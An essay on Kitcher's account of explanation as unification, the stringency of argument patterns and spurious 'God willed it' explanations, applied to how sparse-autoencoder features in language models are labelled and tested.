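# Spurious unification and stringency: when a broad explanation of a neural network is empty

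## Explaining by unifying, and how parts of a neural network get their labels

Spurious unification occurs when a statement or a form of argument covers many facts but explains none of them. Since the 1970s, several writers in the philosophy of science have argued that to explain is to unify, meaning to derive many facts from few patterns of argument. Spurious unification also matters for research on neural networks, where a short description of what one part of a network responds to, or of what a whole network does, can fit thousands of observations without explaining any of them.

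Newton's laws and the sentence "God willed it" show the difference between real and spurious unification. From the laws of motion and gravitation, plus the masses and positions of the bodies, a physicist can derive the orbit of Mars, the orbit of the moon and the fall of an apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats this joining of earthly and heavenly motion as a model case of unification. "God willed it" covers the same three facts and any other fact, because any true statement follows validly from the premises that God willed it and that whatever God wills obtains. Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, recasts an explanation from evolutionary biology in this form and derives the same conclusion as the original.

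If the planets had moved in squares, Newton's derivation would have failed, but the theological one would still have worked with one word changed. A theory that judges explanations only by how much they cover will wrongly rank the theological one above Newton's.

### Explanation as unification

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account of explanation was Carl Hempel's. He held that an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained and whose premises include at least one law of nature. This account accepts some arguments that don't explain their conclusions. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher retells a well-known counterexample in which a magician casts a spell over some table salt. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, this salt is under the spell, so this salt dissolves. The premises are true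 (within the story), the first looks like a law, and the conclusion follows, but the spell isn't why the salt dissolves.

Unificationists reply that an argument explains only as part of a wider system. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given. His example is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. It replaces three unconnected facts about gases (how pressure, volume and temperature vary together, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat they absorb) with one, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics.

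Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) took up the idea that explaining means unifying, which Hempel's school had sometimes suggested as an unofficial view. Friedman counts the facts that remain brute, but Kitcher's fuller account of 1989 counts patterns of derivation. Kitcher holds that science helps us understand nature by "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". A derivation here is the whole sequence of statements from premises to conclusion, with a note of which ones are premises and which follow from which.

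His treatment of Mendel's genetics shows how the same derivation can be repeated. The derivation begins with a gene that has two forms, one dominant and one recessive. It then states which combination of forms goes with which trait, which combination each plant carries, and that a parent passes on either of its two copies with probability one half. These premises give the expected mix of offspring. If both parents carry one copy of each form, a quarter of the offspring should have two dominant copies, half should have one of each, and a quarter should have two recessive copies, so three in four should show the dominant trait. The same steps work for other traits and species, with only the names changed. But for a trait that depends on several genes, or one where neither form fully dominates, nobody can fill in Mendel's pattern with true premises, so geneticists had to refine it.

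The explanatory store is Kitcher's name for the full collection of derivations that count as explanations at a given time. Let K be the set of statements that the scientific community accepts. A systematisation of K is any set of arguments that derives some members of K from others, and there are usually many. Kitcher considers only those in which every step is logically valid, every premise belongs to K, and no pattern of argument is used selectively. For example, a person who accepts one derivation of the orbit of Mars has to accept the matching derivation for Venus. Among these systematisations, the explanatory store, E(K), is the one that best combines many conclusions, few patterns and stringent patterns. Stringency is, roughly, how tightly a pattern restricts the arguments that count as its instances. Kitcher offers no formula for trading off these three criteria, and he allows that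 some bodies of belief may have no definite best systematisation. He also says that E(K) holds the explanations that people with beliefs K would find acceptable, and that whether those explanations are correct is a further question.

So no one can tell whether an argument is explanatory by looking at that argument alone. The length of a flagpole's shadow follows from the flagpole's height, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light, but the height also follows from the length of the shadow, by the same laws. Most people think that the height explains the shadow but not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Kitcher gets this result by asking how each derivation would affect the store. Science already derives the sizes of things such as mountains, stars, animals and flagpoles from how they came about and what has happened to them since. If we add a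 pattern that derives sizes from shadows, we have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we replace the old pattern with the shadow pattern, we lose conclusions, because many objects cast no shadow from which anyone could work out all their dimensions.

"God willed it" is a harder case for the store than the flagpole. It yields every statement in K from a single pattern. It also satisfies the rule about premises, at least in a community that already believes that God wills whatever happens. Nothing could beat it on range of conclusions or economy of patterns, so it can be excluded only for lack of stringency.

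### Tokens, activations and features

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is a unit of the network that produces one number in such a list.

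It is hard to understand a network by finding out what each neuron responds to, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several kinds of text that have nothing evident in common. The usual explanation is that a network represents more things than it has neurons, so it spreads each of them over many neurons.

Researchers try to undo this spreading with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active units out of a large set. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual form. Call the model's list of activations for one token h. An encoder turns h into another list, z, which is normally much longer. A decoder then tries to rebuild h as b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and D is a table with one column for each entry of z. Training adjusts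 the encoder, b and D so as to make this quantity small, on average over many tokens:

‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on activity in z, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Because activity costs something, most entries of z end up at zero for any given token. (Some versions do without the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest entries.)

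Each entry of z, together with its column in D, is a feature. The feature fires on a token when its entry is above zero. Instead of the model's dense list of thousands of numbers, the researcher now has a short list of the features that fired, such as feature 812 at strength 5, feature 20,417 at strength 2, and perhaps a few dozen more.

Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing its input accurately with few active units. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that this is separate from whether the features match any particular structure a researcher hopes to find. The training doesn't specify what the units should stand for, so the features come without names.

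### How a feature gets its label

A feature label is a short description of what makes a feature fire. Autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for anyone to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels.

1. Run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, and record where each feature fires and how strongly. For each feature keep the passages with the strongest firing, perhaps a few dozen, and mark the tokens on which it fired.
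2. Give these passages to a language model and ask what the marked tokens have in common. If they are "chopped", "diced" and "minced", the answer might be "verbs for cutting food". It might also be "words related to actions", which is true of all of them too.
3. Take other passages, which played no part in the second step, some where the feature fires and some where it does not. Give a judge, usually another language model, the label and the passages without the marks, and ask for a prediction of where the feature fires.
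4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity and turn the agreement into a score. Scoring methods differ, and a bad one can flatter a bad label.

The label from the second step fits every example on the page, but it still needs testing. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. They grade the support for it as weak when it rests only on selected examples where the feature fires, and as moderate when the label also predicts, on unseen examples, both when the feature fires and when it doesn't. Selected examples are weak support because labels of very different breadth can fit them. For the cutting verbs, "verbs for cutting food", "words related to actions" and plain "words" all fit the marked tokens. "Stir" and "add" are unmarked in the same recipes, which counts against the two broader labels. A reader might notice this, but someone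 asked only what the marked tokens share has no reason to look for it.

Precision and recall measure how well a label matches its feature. Precision is the percentage of tokens picked out by the label that also activate the feature. Recall is the percentage of tokens activating the feature that the label also picks out. Suppose a test text has 1,000 tokens, 10 of which activate the cutting feature. A judge applying the label "verbs for cutting food" marks 12 tokens, including 9 of those 10. Precision is then 9 out of 12, or 75%, and recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. If the judge instead applies the label "words related to actions" and marks 100 tokens, including all 10 that activate the feature, recall rises to 100% but precision drops to 10%.

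A label can have low precision because of a defect in the autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such defect, absorption, in which a more specialised feature comes to carry a broader property. For example, a feature for cutting verbs might not fire on "julienned" because a feature for that one word fires instead. The label "cutting verbs" would then wrongly predict that the first feature fires on "julienned", though the network may well represent that someone is cutting something.

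### Two kinds of broad explanation

A feature label fits Kitcher's picture fairly well. Each firing becomes the conclusion of one short derivation. For example, the feature fires on verbs for cutting food, "diced" is such a verb, so the feature fires on "diced". The same derivation works for other tokens, so a single sentence accounts for thousands of firings. The label identifies which tokens make the feature fire, but not how the network produces that response or what it does with it afterwards. Lamsiyah and colleagues also separate these questions, since a description can make good predictions about a feature without identifying any computation that the original model uses.

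If someone labels the same feature "words related to actions", the label is meant to explain the same firings, but it also covers every verb of motion or speech. Taken literally, it leads to false predictions, because the feature doesn't fire on "walked" or "wrote". If it only means that the feature has something to do with actions, it is true but gives no prediction about any particular token. The words "related to" make it easy to switch from the literal reading to the loose one when a counterexample turns up.

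The other kind of broad explanation concerns a whole model. A familiar example is "It does pattern matching." This is meant to explain why the model solves a well-known puzzle but stumbles when someone rewords it, why it can write a passable sonnet, and why it invents a reference to a book that does not exist. The speaker usually also means to contrast pattern matching with reasoning, and so to say something about what the model cannot do. Whether the claim explains any of this depends on what would count against it. If the speaker takes a right answer to an unfamiliar problem as evidence that the model matched a deep pattern, and a wrong answer as evidence that it matched a shallow one, then the claim is a catch-all claim, a statement about a whole model that fits any behaviour the model could show.

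A vague feature label is much easier to catch than the vague claim that a model only matches patterns. A feature either fires on a token or doesn't, so anyone can count how often it fires on the tokens its label covers, and a label that covers too much will have lower precision. There is no agreed list of cases in which a model does something other than match patterns, so the broader claim can't be tested by counting until a defender says what such a case would look like.

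## What makes one explanation pattern more stringent than another

The case against "God willed it" depends on stringency, so a unificationist needs some way to tell how stringent a pattern is. Roland describes stringency as how difficult a pattern is to instantiate, that is, to turn into an actual argument by filling its blanks. Kitcher gives two rules, labelled (T) and (R), that compare patterns part by part and settle which is more stringent for some pairs, but he gives no scale for this difficulty.

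### The parts of an argument pattern

An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, a set of filling instructions and a classification. A schematic argument is a list of sentences in which letters take the place of some of the words. Roland quotes one of Kitcher's favourite examples, which explains why two groups of organisms share a trait by tracing both to one ancestor:

1. G and G′ descend from a common ancestor, G₀.
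2. Members of G₀ had F.
3. F is heritable.
4. Nothing modified F on the way from G₀ to G or from G₀ to G′.
5. Therefore members of G and G′ have F.

The filling instructions allow F to be replaced by the name of any trait, and G and G′ by the names of groups of organisms. (Kitcher's longer 1989 version also requires the name of the ancestral species.) The classification lists lines 1 to 4 as premises and line 5 as deduced from them.

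Replacing G with "penguins", G′ with "sparrows" and F with "feathers" gives an argument that penguins and sparrows have feathers because their common ancestor did. This argument is an instance of the pattern because it has the right number of lines, each line fills in the matching line of the pattern according to the filling instructions, and each line has the role the classification gives it. An argument that penguins have feathers because feathers keep them warm isn't an instance, whatever its merits, because it has none of these lines.

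Bats and sparrows both have wings, and "wings" names a trait, so the pattern admits an argument that they inherited wings from a common ancestor. That argument explains nothing, because the ancestor had no wings. Stringency, however, concerns only which arguments the pattern admits as candidates. Kitcher handles false premises with a separate rule, which removes any candidate with a premise outside K, the community's accepted beliefs. He also points out that groups can come to share a trait by convergence, as bats and sparrows did, and that biologists need other patterns for those cases.

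### Fewer permitted substitutions

Rule (T) compares two patterns that have the same classification, and it goes line by line. For a blank t in a line of the first pattern, let I(t) be the set of expressions that its filling instructions allow there, and let I′(t) be the set that the second pattern allows in the corresponding place. The first line is at least as tight as the second if the two lines have the same logical form, every blank in the first corresponds to a blank in the second, and

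I(t) ⊆ I′(t) for every blank t.

The first line is tighter if, in addition, I(t) is a proper subset of I′(t) for some blank, or the first line has a fixed word where the second has a blank. In the subset case, the second pattern allows everything the first does there, and more. One pattern is more stringent than another if all its lines are at least as tight and at least one is tighter.

Suppose biology covered only five groups of organisms (sparrows, penguins, bats, dogs and whales) and eight traits (feathers, hair, wings, egg-laying, a four-chambered heart, a backbone, a five-fingered forelimb and seven neck bones). The five groups make ten pairs. We can count the arguments that four versions of the common-descent pattern would allow, ignoring the ancestor's name.

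| Version | In place of F | In place of G and G′ | Arguments admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trait | any of the 8 traits | any 2 of the 5 groups | 80 |
| Skeleton | any of the 3 skeletal traits | any 2 of the 5 groups | 30 |
| Mammal skeleton | any of the 3 skeletal traits | any 2 of the 3 mammals | 9 |
| Feathers | the fixed word "feathers" | any 2 of the 5 groups | 10 |

By (T), the skeleton version is more stringent than the any-trait version, and the mammal-skeleton version is more stringent than either. The feathers version is also more stringent than the any-trait version, since it has a fixed word where the other has a blank. But (T) does not rank the feathers version against the mammal-skeleton version, even though one admits ten arguments and the other nine. The feathers version is stricter about the trait but laxer about the groups, and (T) ranks one version as more stringent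 than another only if its set of substitutions lies inside the other's.

Taken literally, (T) also makes the feathers version more stringent than the skeleton version, although feathers are not part of the skeleton and the two versions have no instance in common. This happens because Kitcher's wording doesn't require the fixed word to be one of the substitutions that the other pattern allows. Adding that requirement would easily fix the problem, and he doesn't claim that his rules are complete.

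The number of blanks is a poor guide to stringency. Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, summarises Kitcher as holding that stringency rises with the number of schematic letters and with the difficulty of meeting the filling instructions. Rule (T) bears out the point about difficulty but not the one about letters. Ducheyne reproduces the pattern that Kitcher gave in 1981 for Newton's treatment of a single body. In slightly different words, it runs:

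1. A force β acts on the body α.
2. The body accelerates at the rate γ.
3. Any force equals mass times acceleration.
4. So β equals the mass of α times γ.
5. δ = θ.

Replacing the word "force" with a sixth letter would make the pattern less stringent, because it would admit more arguments. Line 5 shows how much the filling instructions matter. It has no words, and without the instructions it could be any equation. Kitcher's pattern requires δ to be the position of the body and θ to be an explicit function of time, so the line states where the body will be at each moment.

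### Steps that one pattern leaves open

Rule (R) covers pairs of patterns that differ in how they get from premises to conclusion. Suppose one pattern derives a line from earlier lines "by some principle of heredity" without specifying the principle. A second pattern has the same lines plus some intermediate ones, and its classification lists exactly which step leads to which. Let D be the set of derivations of the line that the first pattern allows, and D′ the set that the second allows. The second pattern is more stringent if D′ ⊆ D wherever the two patterns differ, and D′ is a proper subset at least once.

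Kitcher's longer version of common descent, which he calls Homology, has this kind of detail. In the short version, line 5 follows directly from lines 1 to 4. In Homology, the derivation moves along the lineage one species at a time. Almost all members of the ancestral species had the trait. Almost all members of the next species were the offspring of two parents with the trait, and almost all such offspring had it too, so almost all members of that species had it. The derivation repeats this step for each later species until it reaches the living group.

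Suppose that the imaginary biology also accepts a principle by which a trait can vanish for some generations and then return. A version of common descent that allows any principle of heredity would then admit 160 arguments, two for each of the 80 ways of filling the blanks, while a version that specifies the step from parents to offspring would admit 80.

### Too loose, too strict, and the measure of unifying power

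If a pattern restricts neither its words nor its inferences, every argument is an instance of it. A pattern with no blanks and every step specified has only one instance, the argument it spells out. Kitcher calls both cases degenerate. Logicians use patterns that restrict the inferences but not the words, such as "All A are B; x is A; so x is B". Scientific patterns usually restrict both. In 1981 Kitcher added a separate requirement against fixed words that do nothing to limit a pattern's conclusions.

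A pattern with only one instance is as stringent as a pattern can be. Judged by stringency alone, the argument about penguins, sparrows and feathers, written out in full with no blanks, would therefore rank above every pattern in biology, including common descent. But it would account for only one shared trait, and accounting for a hundred this way would take a hundred patterns.

Besides stringency, Kitcher's measure of unifying power therefore counts conclusions (more is better) and patterns (fewer is better). He gives the three no weights, and *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) describes this omission as intentional.

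Kitcher's rule (C) covers cases where the three quantities don't conflict. It ranks one set of patterns above another if the first yields at least the same conclusions, if each of its patterns can be paired with a different pattern in the second set and is at least as stringent as its partner, and if the first set has fewer patterns, a pattern more stringent than its partner, or more conclusions. The rule does not rank common descent above its hundred single-instance rivals, because common descent has far fewer patterns but is less stringent than any of them. It does not rank the rivals above common descent either, because a hundred patterns can't each be paired with a different pattern in a set of one.

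Kitcher hoped that such conflicts would not matter, because some third set of patterns would always combine the virtues of the two competitors. It would have no more patterns than either, each at least as stringent as its counterparts in the other two sets, and would yield everything that either yields. He calls this principle (O), for optimism, and admits that he doesn't know whether it is true. It is false in this case. Common descent is a single pattern, so the third set could contain only one. That pattern would have to be as stringent as a single-instance pattern, so it could have no blanks and would yield one conclusion instead of a hundred. Excluding single-instance patterns would not help much, because the same reasoning applies to fifty patterns with two instances each. Kitcher would have to exclude those another way, such as by his ban on contrived patterns.

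So preferring common descent to a hundred separate stories rests on a judgement that the saving in patterns is worth the loss of stringency. Few people would dispute that judgement in this case, but scientists have made the same kind of trade when the choice was less lopsided. The pattern that Kitcher calls Refined Mendel includes a general law that genes at different places on the chromosomes are inherited independently. But genes that lie close together on one chromosome tend to be inherited together. The pattern's successor, which Kitcher names after the geneticist T. H. Morgan, replaces the law with an equation that has a blank for the probability that two genes are inherited together. Refined Mendel in effect fixed this probability at 0.5, which is right for genes on different chromosomes, but for genes on the same one it can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Morgan's pattern is looser and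 yields more conclusions, so (C) doesn't rank it above Refined Mendel, even though no geneticist would return to the older pattern.

Ducheyne gives an example where it is harder to tell whether such a trade is a good one. Newton explained the tides by the pull of the moon and the sun, but the tide at any one harbour also depends on the local geography. At Batsha, in present-day Vietnam, the water stayed still on the day after the moon crossed the equator. Newton supposed that two equal tides reached the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, so that the flood of one cancelled the ebb of the other. Other harbours need different assumptions, and Ducheyne concludes that no single argument pattern covers them all.

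A defender of Kitcher can answer that local facts belong in the blanks, as the genes of a particular pea plant do in Mendel's pattern. This seems right if the filling instruction is something like "the routes by which the tide arrives and the delay on each". But if the instruction has to be "whatever local circumstances produce the tide that sailors observe", one pattern covers every harbour only because it would fit any tide at any of them.

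### A feature label as an argument pattern

The short derivation behind a feature label is an instance of this argument pattern:

1. Token t has property P.
2. Feature f fires on tokens that have P.
3. Therefore f fires on t.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, and line 3 follows from them. If f, P and t are all blanks, every feature label fits this pattern. A particular label fills in f and P and leaves only t blank.

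(T) can rank the label "verbs for cutting food" as more stringent than "words related to actions" only if the filling instructions for t specify which tokens count as having P. Each label has a fixed phrase in place of P, and (T) does not compare fixed phrases. In the earlier test text of 1,000 tokens, a judge applying the cutting label marked 12 tokens and a judge applying the action label marked 100. If the 12 are all among the 100, the cutting label allows a proper subset of the substitutions that the action label allows, so by (T) it is more stringent.

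The breadth of P also affects line 2. For the cutting label, "f fires on most tokens that have P" is true and makes line 3 likely for any one of them. For the action label, f fires on about one in ten tokens that have P, so the best prediction for any one action word is that f doesn't fire.

It is often unclear what counts as P in an ordinary English label. For example, "verbs for cutting food" may or may not include "crush" and "carve". In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this uncertainty by having a language model write labels in a small formal language. A symbol matches one exact string, such as "color". A lexeme matches every form of a word, including "colors" and "coloring". A field matches a whole domain of meaning, so the field for colour includes "red" and "blue". By (T), a symbol label for "color" is more stringent than a lexeme label for it,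 because the symbol's matches are a proper subset of the lexeme's. (T) does not rank the lexeme against the field, because only the lexeme matches "coloring" and only the field matches "red". A modifier can also restrict any label to a context. For example, colour words in political contexts include the "Green" of "Green Party" but not the "green" of "green apple".

Despite these restrictions, Boggust and colleagues found that their labels did about as well as ordinary ones on 100 features from each layer of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The formal labels were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one common way of writing labels in English. One of the English labels described the sequence 54 as a sign of a year, a time or some other number that often goes with events, which leaves it unclear whether the feature should fire on a 54 in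 a price. The formal label matches the string "54", so it covers that case. A formal label can still be broad, though, because someone can choose a very wide field, and a language model still has to decide what belongs in it.

A label can be fairly strict about which tokens a feature fires on and still not identify the feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled by hand after looking at where each one fired. The experts used only 235 different labels, and they gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features. That label rules out most of the words in any text, but it doesn't distinguish those 101 features from one another. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among about seven equally likely ones. Some of this is harmless, since features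 in different layers of a network can respond to the same words. But the experts had added notes to 70 of the features, and in 39 of those notes they hedged with words such as "mostly" or "mainly".

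## "God willed it" and other explanations that fit any fact

On Kitcher's measure, the only thing wrong with "God willed it" is its low stringency. His theory is therefore in trouble if someone can make such an explanation more stringent without making it better. Kitcher saw this difficulty in 1981 and added a requirement to address it. Gijsbers argues that the requirement excludes some good explanations and lets empty ones through. Roland has built a theological rival to the whole of science that he considers as stringent and economical as science itself.

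### Every fact as its own explanation

The simplest explanation that fits any fact is the fact itself. Why do sparrows have feathers? Because sparrows have feathers. As an argument pattern, this has one blank:

1. α.
2. Therefore α.

In the pattern "α, therefore α", α can be any sentence in K, the set of beliefs the community accepts. Each resulting argument is valid and has a premise in K, so it is allowed in a systematisation of K. This one pattern yields everything in K, which is infinitely many conclusions, since Kitcher takes K to include whatever follows logically from its members. But the pattern isn't stringent, because it has no fixed words and accepts any sentence the community believes. The "God willed it" pattern is only a little longer: "God willed that α; whatever God wills obtains; therefore α."

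Gijsbers concludes that the self-explaining pattern has little unifying power, if any. That seems right, but it depends on the same kind of judgement that favours common descent over a hundred separate stories. Replacing all the patterns of science with "α, therefore α" would also reduce the number of patterns, and would add conclusions, but in this case unificationists have to say that the loss of stringency is too great.

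Kitcher could perhaps rely on that judgement if the pattern had to stay loose, but it doesn't. Gijsbers sets out a procedure, which Kitcher himself had pointed out, for turning any set of patterns into an equally unifying set of self-explanations. In the imaginary biology of five groups and eight traits, where common descent admits 80 arguments, it goes like this:

1. Find the arguments whose premises biologists accept. Suppose there are 26 of them, with 26 different conclusions, such as "sparrows and penguins have feathers".
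2. Write down "α, therefore α" again, with filling instructions that allow only those 26 sentences in place of α.
3. Do the same for every other pattern in science.

The new pattern yields exactly the same conclusions as common descent. It allows 26 arguments where common descent allows 80, so it is harder to instantiate. The number of patterns stays the same. The new set therefore does at least as well as the old one on all three criteria, even though it uses each conclusion to explain itself.

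Kitcher's measure compares finished sets of arguments, regardless of how anyone arrived at them, so the list of 26 sentences can be written with the help of common descent.

Gijsbers adds that Kitcher's 1989 account, which doesn't discuss the problem, is just as vulnerable. Read strictly, its rules give a slightly different result. Rule (T) can't compare the two patterns, because common descent has four premises and the self-explaining pattern has one. Rule (R) doesn't apply either, because neither deriving a sentence from itself nor deriving it from facts about ancestors is a special case of the other. Rule (C) depends on these comparisons, so it ranks neither set of patterns above the other. This is still bad for unificationists, who need common descent to rank higher.

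A feature label can be empty in the same way. The label "tokens on which feature 812 fires" has 100% precision and recall but explains nothing. A judge scoring the label would catch this, because nobody can apply it to unmarked text without already knowing where the feature fires. A label that lists the tokens seen so far ("chopped", "diced", "minced") is like the narrowed pattern. The judge can apply it, and it looks perfect until the test text includes a cutting verb that isn't on the list. Kitcher's theory has no equivalent of the judge. K already contains the statements that need explaining, so each can serve as a premise.

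### The requirement of 1981

Kitcher's remedy is to test a pattern by loosening its filling instructions. The schematic argument stays the same, but each blank may now be filled with any expression of the same grammatical type, so any sentence may replace a sentence and any name may replace a name. If the loosened pattern could be used to derive any sentence, the original pattern's unification is spurious.

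His reason is that in such a pattern "the nonlogical vocabulary that remains is idling". Nonlogical vocabulary is every word except logical words such as "not", "if" and "all". When the fixed words of a pattern don't limit what can go in the blanks, all the restrictions come from the filling instructions, and whoever wrote those could just as well have written others. The pattern's apparent stringency then doesn't reflect anything scientists believe about the world.

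The narrowed self-explanation fails this test. It admits only 26 sentences, but once any sentence may replace α, it derives every sentence. "God willed it" also fails, however carefully someone restricts α. It has plenty of nonlogical words, but even with all of them kept, the pattern derives any sentence once the restriction is lifted.

The common descent pattern passes. Its last line is "members of G and G′ have F", so even with the loosest instructions we could derive that members of any two groups have any property, but not that the tide at Batsha stood still. Kitcher's pattern for Newton also passes, though more narrowly. From its last line, δ = θ, we could derive an equation giving the number of planets, but not that sparrows have feathers.

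### Red roses and things bigger than the moon

Gijsbers works out exactly which patterns the requirement excludes. If a pattern's last line contains a fixed word, the pattern can derive only sentences that contain that word, however loose the instructions are. So a pattern fails only if its last line is a single letter that stands for a whole sentence.

He argues that this excludes too much. Suppose someone asks why a certain rose is red, and the answer is that John planted it and John plants only red roses. One way to write this explanation is:

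1. α.
2. If α, then β.
3. Therefore β.

Here α is "John planted this rose" and β is "this rose is red". The requirement excludes the pattern because its last line is a bare letter, but the answer does seem to explain why the rose is red.

A unificationist can save this example with a more specific pattern, such as "y planted rose x; y plants only roses of colour z; therefore rose x has colour z". Its last line contains fixed words, so it passes. Gijsbers, however, also gives a general reason for thinking that Kitcher needs bare logical forms. If science can explain p and can explain q, it can surely explain "p and q", and likewise anything else that follows from statements it can explain. He sees three ways to build this into the theory:

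1. Add every valid form of inference to the explanatory store as a pattern of its own. There are infinitely many of them, so the store loses all its economy, and the requirement excludes some of them anyway.
2. Add a single pattern, "α, therefore β", where α must be a set of statements that the store already explains and β must follow from them. This pattern ends in a bare letter, so the requirement excludes it.
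3. Allow logical inferences but don't count them as patterns. A set made up entirely of logical inferences, for instance of self-explanations, then has the greatest unifying power of all.

Gijsbers's conclusion that the requirement would make unification impossible goes too far, because unificationists have a separate reason to reject "α, therefore β". That pattern would let a flagpole's shadow explain the flagpole's height, because the height follows from the length of the shadow and other statements that have explanations. Conjunctions such as "p and q" also need not cause trouble. Gijsbers describes a theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert in which a body of knowledge may contain P and Q but not, as a further item, "P and Q". If Kitcher trimmed K in the same way, it would contain no conjunctions to derive.

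The objection that the requirement excludes too little is harder to answer. Gijsbers's example is:

1. α is bigger than the moon.
2. Therefore α is bigger than the moon.

The filling instructions allow only objects that some pattern in science already shows to be bigger than the moon. Even with looser instructions, this pattern could derive only sentences that say something is bigger than the moon, so it passes the test. For common descent, the pattern "members of G and G′ have F, therefore members of G and G′ have F", restricted to the 26 accepted combinations, passes in the same way.

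Kitcher's requirement applies only to a pattern's last line, and a copy of this kind has the same last line as the original. The requirement therefore can't exclude the copy without excluding the original too. The words "bigger than the moon" also matter, because they limit what can be derived from the pattern. The copy is empty because it is circular, and the requirement doesn't test for circularity.

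Not everyone accepts that unificationism has this problem. *Metaphysical Explanation* applies Kitcher's approach to metaphysical rather than scientific explanation, and treats irreflexivity, the principle that nothing explains itself, as inherited directly from his theory of science. Gijsbers's copies threaten this claim because they are as stringent as the patterns they copy, unlike the loose form "α, therefore α", whose stringency is too low to matter.

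If Kitcher banned arguments whose conclusion is also a premise, anyone could get round the ban by adding something irrelevant to the premise, as in "sparrows have feathers and gold is a metal, therefore sparrows have feathers". A better repair is to count premises, an approach Gijsbers finds in Schurz and Lambert's theory. The theory divides a body of knowledge into basic statements and the statements that follow from them. Deriving an observed fact moves it out of the basic group, which counts as a gain, and adding a new hypothesis to that group counts as a loss. A self-explanation gains nothing because its premise stays in the basic group.

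In this theory, adding a hypothesis also reduces unification more than deriving one fact increases it. "God willed that sparrows have feathers" explains only one fact, so adding it makes the whole less unified. Ordinary uses of "God willed it" all have this defect, since each new fact needs a new premise about God's will.

### "God willed that" in front of every premise

Roland constructs a theological explanation that isn't circular and doesn't need a new premise for each fact. His target is Kitcher's answer to what Kitcher calls the worry about the obsessive unifier, that scientists who are too eager for unity will impose it on a world that lacks it. Kitcher answered that they would notice. No single pattern has true instances that cover all the cases, so scientists have to use many patterns. Roland doubts that they are in a position to notice this, because he can turn all their patterns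 into theological ones. Common descent becomes:

1. God willed that G and G′ be descended from a common ancestor, G₀.
2. God willed that members of G₀ have F.
3. God willed that F be heritable.
4. God willed that nothing modify F on the way from G₀ to G or from G₀ to G′.
5. Whatever God wills obtains.
6. Therefore members of G and G′ have F.

The general recipe, which Roland calls GOD, puts "God willed that" before each premise of a pattern and adds the line "whatever God wills obtains". The conclusion and the filling instructions stay the same. He calls patterns changed this way "redeemed", and he imagines a community that has redeemed every pattern it uses.

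This community can explain everything the original one could, with the same number of patterns. According to Roland, the patterns are also equally stringent, because every way of filling the blanks in the original also works in the redeemed version, and vice versa. In the imaginary biology, each version of common descent allows 80 arguments. The redeemed version is not circular either, because lines 1 to 5 give the original four premises and line 6 follows from those in the ordinary way.

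Kitcher requires that an explanation's premises be accepted, and one might object that a secular community doesn't accept these. Roland asks only that the conclusion be in K, and he notes that Kitcher recognises his own condition as an idealisation, since K sometimes grows when someone gives an explanation. The strict condition wouldn't help Kitcher much anyway, because it would rule out redeemed patterns only for people who don't already believe in God's will. For believers, the two sets of patterns would still rank equally.

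Roland suggests that the redeemed patterns might even unify better. Kitcher held in 1981 that a set of patterns unifies better if its members share a common core, a smaller pattern that each of them contains. Redeemed patterns share something similar, but it surrounds them instead of sitting inside them.

Roland doesn't mention Kitcher's 1981 requirement, which gives a mixed result here. Redeemed common descent passes because it ends with "members of G and G′ have F". Every other redeemed pattern also has the same last line as its original, so it passes or fails as the original does. GOD itself, written out as a pattern, fails because it ends in a bare letter. Roland's filling instructions restrict that letter to the conclusions of patterns already in use, and without this restriction GOD could be used to derive any sentence.

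A believer who says that one pattern, GOD, covers all of science is therefore relying on a pattern that Kitcher can exclude. A believer who counts the redeemed patterns separately avoids the requirement, but then has exactly as many patterns as everyone else. Neither believer can claim greater unity, but the tie in the second case is still a problem for Kitcher, who needs a reason to prefer the original patterns.

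### Reasons to leave God out

The obvious reason is that God does nothing in these explanations. Roland considers a version of this reply based on Kitcher's answer to Larry Laudan, a philosopher who argued that current theories are probably wrong in various ways because many successful past theories were. Kitcher answered that the mistaken parts of past theories were idle, meaning they contributed nothing to the successful predictions and explanations, so their failure is weak evidence against the parts that did contribute. He identifies the working parts of a theory by checking what its successful argument patterns refer to. A defender could say that God is likewise idle in the redeemed patterns and that scientists can remove God from them.

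Roland replies that this depends on which set of patterns one checks. The redeemed patterns refer to God in every premise, so by Kitcher's criterion God is a working part of the explanation. The original patterns don't refer to God, but checking only those assumes that they are the better set, which is the point in dispute.

This reply succeeds against Kitcher's way of finding idle parts, but we can also find them using only the redeemed patterns. If we delete the words "God willed that" and line 5 from redeemed common descent, what remains is still a valid argument with the same conclusions and the same 80 instances, so the deleted parts did not restrict the pattern. The extra steps in Kitcher's Homology pattern do restrict it, because without them it would admit more arguments.

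Kitcher would have to add this deletion test to his theory, because his measure doesn't penalise surplus words. A believer could object that the deleted words explain why the ancestor had feathers. But that is the plain "God willed it" explanation again, which needs a separate premise about God's will for each fact.

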